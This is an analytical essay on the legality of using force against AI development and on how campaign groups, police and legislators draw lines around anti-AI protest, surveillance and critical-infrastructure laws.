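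Training a model isn't an armed attack, even if the model might later help with one. A government whose scientists accidentally release a dangerous AI is even further from having committed one. Article XII asserts that self-defence may nevertheless require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could be fast and destructive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that other states could consider a bid for dominance an act of war. Both claims depend on a much broader reading of existing law.

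Past strikes on nuclear sites provide little legal support for using force against AI development. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that states are willing to use force in this way, but many international lawyers thought they were illegal.

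The best argument for a looser rule is that a state might have to stop a training run because nobody could stop the finished model, but other countries could use the same argument. Under it, China would currently have the stronger claim to strike first because the United States leads in AI, and Americans who favour the looser rule probably wouldn't accept a Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia.

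States can also plead necessity, as Wynd Kaufmyn did, but the UN's International Law Commission concluded that this plea can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression.

#### The Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace. At least nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the decision.

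In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines North Korea stealing chips, building an unmonitored data centre and ignoring demands to close it. He would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation, which he thinks is unlikely. The Security Council could authorise the strike, which would give it a sound legal basis. Without that authorisation, it would probably be illegal. The council could never authorise a strike against the United States or China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, because either would veto it.

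A new treaty can't easily fix this. Members might consent in advance to some actions on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. But they can't consent for a non-member such as North Korea, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

An illegal strike might still be legitimate. An independent commission concluded that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council hadn't authorised, was illegal but legitimate. But Yugoslav forces were already killing and expelling people in Kosovo, whereas a government that bombed an AI project would be relying on a forecast that experts dispute.

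### Is it advocacy to call for an air strike?

Yudkowsky's article in *Time* appeared in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter. He thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should track all AI chips sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", including one in a country that had not joined the halt. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt.

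This was advocacy, although the policy was coercive, because he made a public argument and nothing would happen unless governments accepted it. The same is true of someone who campaigns for a statutory moratorium, though the force involved is usually much milder. The article also falls far short of the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, because it didn't urge anyone to break the law imminently.

Yudkowsky's article was lawful in the United States, even if the strike it proposed would amount to an illegal war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires its members to ban "propaganda for war", which the committee that monitors it takes to include propaganda for aggression. But the United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that protects free speech.

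The same standard should apply to supporters of MAIM. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 TIME article by MAIM's proposers, says that countries might threaten sabotage if a rival came close to superintelligence, and discusses how the United States might respond if China took the lead. If Yudkowsky's article counts as a call to violence, then much ordinary writing about deterrence does too.

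Yudkowsky complains that opponents claim he called for "bombing datacenters", words he didn't use. The misquotation leaves out the treaty and the governments enforcing it, which makes his proposal sound like a call for individuals to carry out bombings. He defends his bluntness by arguing that wars often start when one side fails to understand what the other will fight over, as when Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990. Plain language does make a threat easier to avoid, but it doesn't answer John Alioto's complaint about countries that never signed the treaty, and international law mostly supports him on that point.

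## How police, lawmakers and campaign groups draw the line

Campaigners who want to leave force to governments still have to decide what their own members may do. PauseAI asks everyone at its protests to accept a code of conduct. Protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety, and report anyone who breaks the code. These rules prohibit chaining a door shut. They also prohibit derogatory remarks, which include calling an engineer evil, a tactic Geoffrey Miller recommends.

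Stop AI also rejects violence, including violence against property, but it accepts open lawbreaking. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that they fell out with Holly Elmore, who runs the separate group PauseAI US, because they wanted to break the law, and that Elmore said she "kicked them out."

PauseAI's rule is easier to apply because an organiser can usually find out whether an action is legal without deciding whether it is justified. Stop AI's rule allows the kind of protest Martin Luther King led, but its members have to judge for themselves which laws they may break and when to stop.

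### Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers warned police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company then told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

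Stop AI said at the time that it had expelled Kirchner and had told the police it feared for AI developers' safety. At least one other campaigner phoned the AI companies' security teams. The episode is weak evidence that civil disobedience leads to violence, since it is only one case and the rest of the group reportedly still believed in nonviolence when Kirchner argued against it.

Expelling someone dangerous also means that his former colleagues no longer hear what he is saying, and that he loses the people most likely to talk him out of doing harm. Warning the police therefore probably did more to protect OpenAI's staff than the expulsion did.

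### Thirty-four messages

PauseAI had much less information about Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the group's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one message they thought was ambiguous. According to the statement, he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as moderators normally did after a ban. The group stopped the deletion when it realised that investigators might need the messages.

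Goldman quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone about to call a senator could have written the same words, though they sound ominous now. The man who wrote them also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it firmly told him yes, and that he then stopped posting there. A moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know, although people also ask about rules for innocent reasons.

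### What a group should answer for

A campaign group can reasonably be held responsible for what it controls, such as what its leaders say, whom it gives a role, how it moderates its forums and whether it reports threats. It can't control everyone who joins an open server. American law is similar in that, under *Claiborne*, organisers are liable for crimes they direct, authorise or ratify.

A campaign group's responsibility also depends on what it knew. If PauseAI had warned the suspect and then asked him to lead a march, it would need to justify that choice. A moderator who reads a threat against a named person, deletes it and tells nobody has failed, even if the author is a stranger.

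Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who blames AI panic for radicalisation, told Goldman that "the warning signs were there all along", including the lockdown at OpenAI. The lockdown was a good reason for every group to watch for volatile members, but PauseAI couldn't have known from it which members to worry about. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful groups, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This argument is plausible, but it serves PauseAI's interests and is hard to test because nobody can count the attacks a group has prevented.

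### Police and angry posts

In December 2025 a police fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, warned in a confidential bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The Intercept published the bulletin in June 2026 (Sledge and Biddle, 2026, *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*).

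The bulletin's evidence came largely from news reports and social media. One unnamed user wanted to "burn down" data centres. Other posts referred to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*, and one was a Facebook meme. The office admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area, but it still listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists.

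The police had reason to think about attacks, as the shooting in Indianapolis and the firebomb in San Francisco showed four months later. But nobody has shown that the bulletin's indicators would have identified either attacker. The phrase "disruptive First Amendment activity" could also cover residents who boo at a zoning meeting, and it is a strange description of a danger because anything the First Amendment protects is lawful.

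In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

Other agencies now watch for "anti-tech violent extremism", according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Their lists of suspicious activities include monitoring a data centre, which could describe someone planning an attack or a neighbour recording generator noise for the county board.

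### Research on grievance

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, has found such extremism among people with otherwise opposed politics. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) gives the examples of far-right ecofascists and Germany's far-left Volcano Group, which sabotaged a Tesla factory. Lubrano told Goldman that people too easily confuse those who want to destroy technology violently with those who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks ignoring critics who want regulation or a pause can breed resentment and, at the margins, violence.

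Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian scholar of political violence, has developed a theory of how AI could cause violence even if no attacker uses it. He expects grievances to come from changes in the economy, in the power of the state and other institutions, and in people's social and personal lives. He thinks AI is unusual because of an "accountability gap". A worker who loses her job to software, or a person refused benefits by an algorithm, may find no manager or official who made the decision. They may then blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor who approved a data centre. Abrams adds a "tempo problem", the theory's term for AI changing faster than governments can regulate it or put things right.

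The theory rests on historical comparisons, and Veilleux-Lepage hasn't tested it on a representative set of cases. It explains why millions of people might be angry much better than it explains why one of them throws a firebomb, so it can help a government decide which problems to fix but can't help police decide whom to watch. Veilleux-Lepage warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, because treating opposition as a security threat would probably make violence more likely.

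Abrams similarly wants policymakers to respond to legitimate complaints, perhaps with moratoria on data centres while they study the effects, and security agencies to focus narrowly on signs of violent intent. Only 17% of Americans said in 2025 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time.

### What Anthropic's job adverts show

In September 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He called part of it a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment.

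Anthropic's job adverts support some of this. One, for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, lists "activism" among the global threats the employee would track, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. Another is for a specialist who would look for threats on social media and the dark web. The first advert doesn't single out critics of AI, and "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term. But he also quotes an Anthropic security manager who wanted "proactive and predictive and preventative" work, and a company statement to The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process".

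So Anthropic monitors activism as a possible risk and tracks some individuals, but none of this shows that it tracks people merely for opposing AI.

Monitoring a protest can be harmless. Anthropic's staff once learned, with an hour's notice, that organisers had moved a protest forward, so they brought an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. They only needed to know when and where people would gather. Keeping a file on a named protester is more intrusive. Whether it is fair depends on what the protester did to prompt it, which isn't specified in the adverts.

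Anthropic also reported a man to San Francisco police for telling its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking. A weapon and a named target seem enough reason to call the police. But Anthropic, citing its own policy, wouldn't show the police the messages, which made it harder to tell whether he was joking. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects AI companies to report more people as the companies become more hated, including some they know the police shouldn't pursue.

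### Critical-infrastructure laws

Many American states punish trespass and damage more severely at critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power stations. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Congress that at least 17 states had adopted laws since 2016 that they could use against pipeline protesters. In an opinion piece critical of these laws, *States challenge right to protest damage to water, land, environment*, Schneider put the number at 18 but noted that the laws had led to few arrests.

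The West Virginia Legislature's *Enr HB 3504* (2025) includes an offence that carries one to five years in prison, or two to ten for a second conviction. The act also punishes people who conspire to trespass at a critical site if the trespass then takes place, so an organiser can be guilty without being there. In June 2026, Louisiana legislators sent the governor a bill that would add unauthorised entry to critical infrastructure to the crimes that can count as terrorism, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). Prosecutors would still have to prove an intent to intimidate the public or coerce the government.

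Whether these laws cover a data centre depends on how each state defines critical infrastructure, and states keep changing their definitions. Louisiana added new kinds of facility to its list in May 2026 (Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 188 (HB 1033)* (2026)). *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025), a guide by the consultancy MultiState, describes data centres as largely considered critical infrastructure, but a court can convict someone under these laws only if it finds that the statute covers the particular building.

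The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes model bills for state legislators. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act*, an earlier model based on two Oklahoma laws, borrows a federal definition covering assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. A prosecutor might argue that a very large data centre qualifies. Boguslaw reports that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would make this argument easier.

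ALEC's newer model bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, explicitly names data centres, along with hospitals, dams and many other sites. ALEC adopted the bill at its 2026 annual meeting, together with principles opposing bans and moratoria on data centres. The table uses the draft text, which states can change before they pass it.

| What a protester does at a data centre | Result under ALEC's draft |
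|---|---|
| Holds a sign on the public road | No offence |
| Stays in a marked restricted area without permission | Misdemeanour |
| Does so again after a conviction under the act | Felony |
| Does so and causes losses above a limit set by the state | Felony |
| Sprays a slogan on the building | Felony, because damage includes defacing |
| Commits any of these offences with "terrorist intent" | The state's terrorism penalty or, if it has none, 5 to 20 years in prison |

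#### How a sit-in could become a felony

If 20 people walk through an open gate into a fenced yard marked "staff only", sit down and refuse to leave, each of them commits a misdemeanour, even if they break nothing. If they also cost the company $40,000 in lost working time and the state's felony threshold is $10,000, a prosecutor could charge them with a felony.

According to its summary, the draft would preserve protections for lawful protest, journalism and labour activity. Under the draft's opening findings, such conduct shouldn't be a crime merely because it happens near critical infrastructure. However, the draft has no section of exceptions, although its title mentions one. Its clearest safeguard is that protest and civil disobedience don't by themselves prove terrorist intent, but this doesn't protect the people in the yard from the trespass charge.

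They would also have to be careful how they explained themselves. Terrorist intent includes a specific intent to influence government policy "by intimidation or coercion". Wanting to persuade Congress to ban frontier AI wouldn't meet that definition, but if an organiser had promised to keep the data centre shut until Congress gave in, a prosecutor might call that coercion.

The draft could also make an organisation liable if a senior manager "recklessly tolerated" a crime. That is broader than the rule in *Claiborne*, and a court might refuse to apply it to a political campaign.

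Supporters of these laws have a reasonable point, because damaging a data centre that serves a hospital can endanger patients, and ordinary trespass law may not reflect that danger. But legislators could raise penalties only for people who damage equipment or put someone at risk, and leave a peaceful sit-in as ordinary trespass.

A bill before Congress has a similar problem. Under it, anyone who knowingly and wilfully disrupts the construction of a gas pipeline could face up to 20 years in prison. ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* warns that "disrupting" could cover a lawsuit against a pipeline's permit. Courts would probably reject that reading because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the courts, but a small group might drop its lawsuit to avoid the risk.

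### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Britain has gone further by banning a whole group, Palestine Action, which had damaged the premises of companies it linked to Israel's military. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft. The next month the government banned the group under the Terrorism Act 2000, with Parliament's approval.

In Britain, serious damage to property can count as terrorism even if nobody is in danger. The person responsible must intend to influence the government or intimidate the public, and must be acting for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The definition also covers serious disruption of an electronic system, so it might include a group that corrupted AI models to force a moratorium, but ordinarily not one that sat in OpenAI's doorway.

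Banning a group affects many people who have damaged nothing. Belonging to a banned group, or inviting support for it, can lead to 14 years in prison. Police arrested more than 2,000 people after the ban on Palestine Action, most of them for holding signs that supported the group.

In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful. It found that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, and that the ordinary criminal law could deal with its other crimes. It also found that the ban interfered disproportionately with freedom of expression and assembly, and that the home secretary had not followed the government's own policy on when to ban a group. The government appealed, and the court left the ban in place in the meantime, so supporters still risked prosecution.

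The United States can list foreign terrorist organisations, but it has no similar law for banning a domestic group, and the First Amendment protects people who only express support for one. An American prosecutor could charge the people who damaged the aircraft, but not the people who only held signs.

### Missing an attacker, or treating a critic as one

Police can miss someone who is preparing an attack or treat a peaceful critic as a threat, and they can't avoid both errors completely. Watching more people may catch more attackers, but it will also put more peaceful critics under surveillance.

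Suppose 200,000 people in a region criticise data centres online, and four of them are preparing an attack. If police investigate everyone who posts something furious, their suspects might include three of the four and 2% of the other critics, or about 4,000 people. About one suspect in 1,300 would be preparing an attack. If police investigate only people who name a target and take a step towards attacking it, their suspects might include two of the four and 20 other critics, so one in 11 would be preparing an attack.

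The narrower method misses one more attacker than the broader one, so more people could die. But police can't properly investigate 4,000 people, so in practice the broader method might not stop any more attacks.

Abrams describes a 2026 case in which the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. One suspect had been in contact with a group that complained, among other things, about data centres using up local water. Thousands of peaceful residents make the same complaint and very few of them plan violence, so the complaint alone is a poor warning sign.

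Conduct can mislead police too, as with the neighbour who records a data centre's noise. They need some evidence of what she intends, such as a threat or an attempt to get explosives. Her opinions may help them understand her motive once they have that evidence, but shouldn't be the reason they start investigating.

Police also depend on campaigners for warnings. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner far better than any analyst reading social media did, and they told the police they feared what he might do. They would have had much less reason to give that warning if the police had already regarded all of them as extremists, or if belonging to Stop AI had been a crime.
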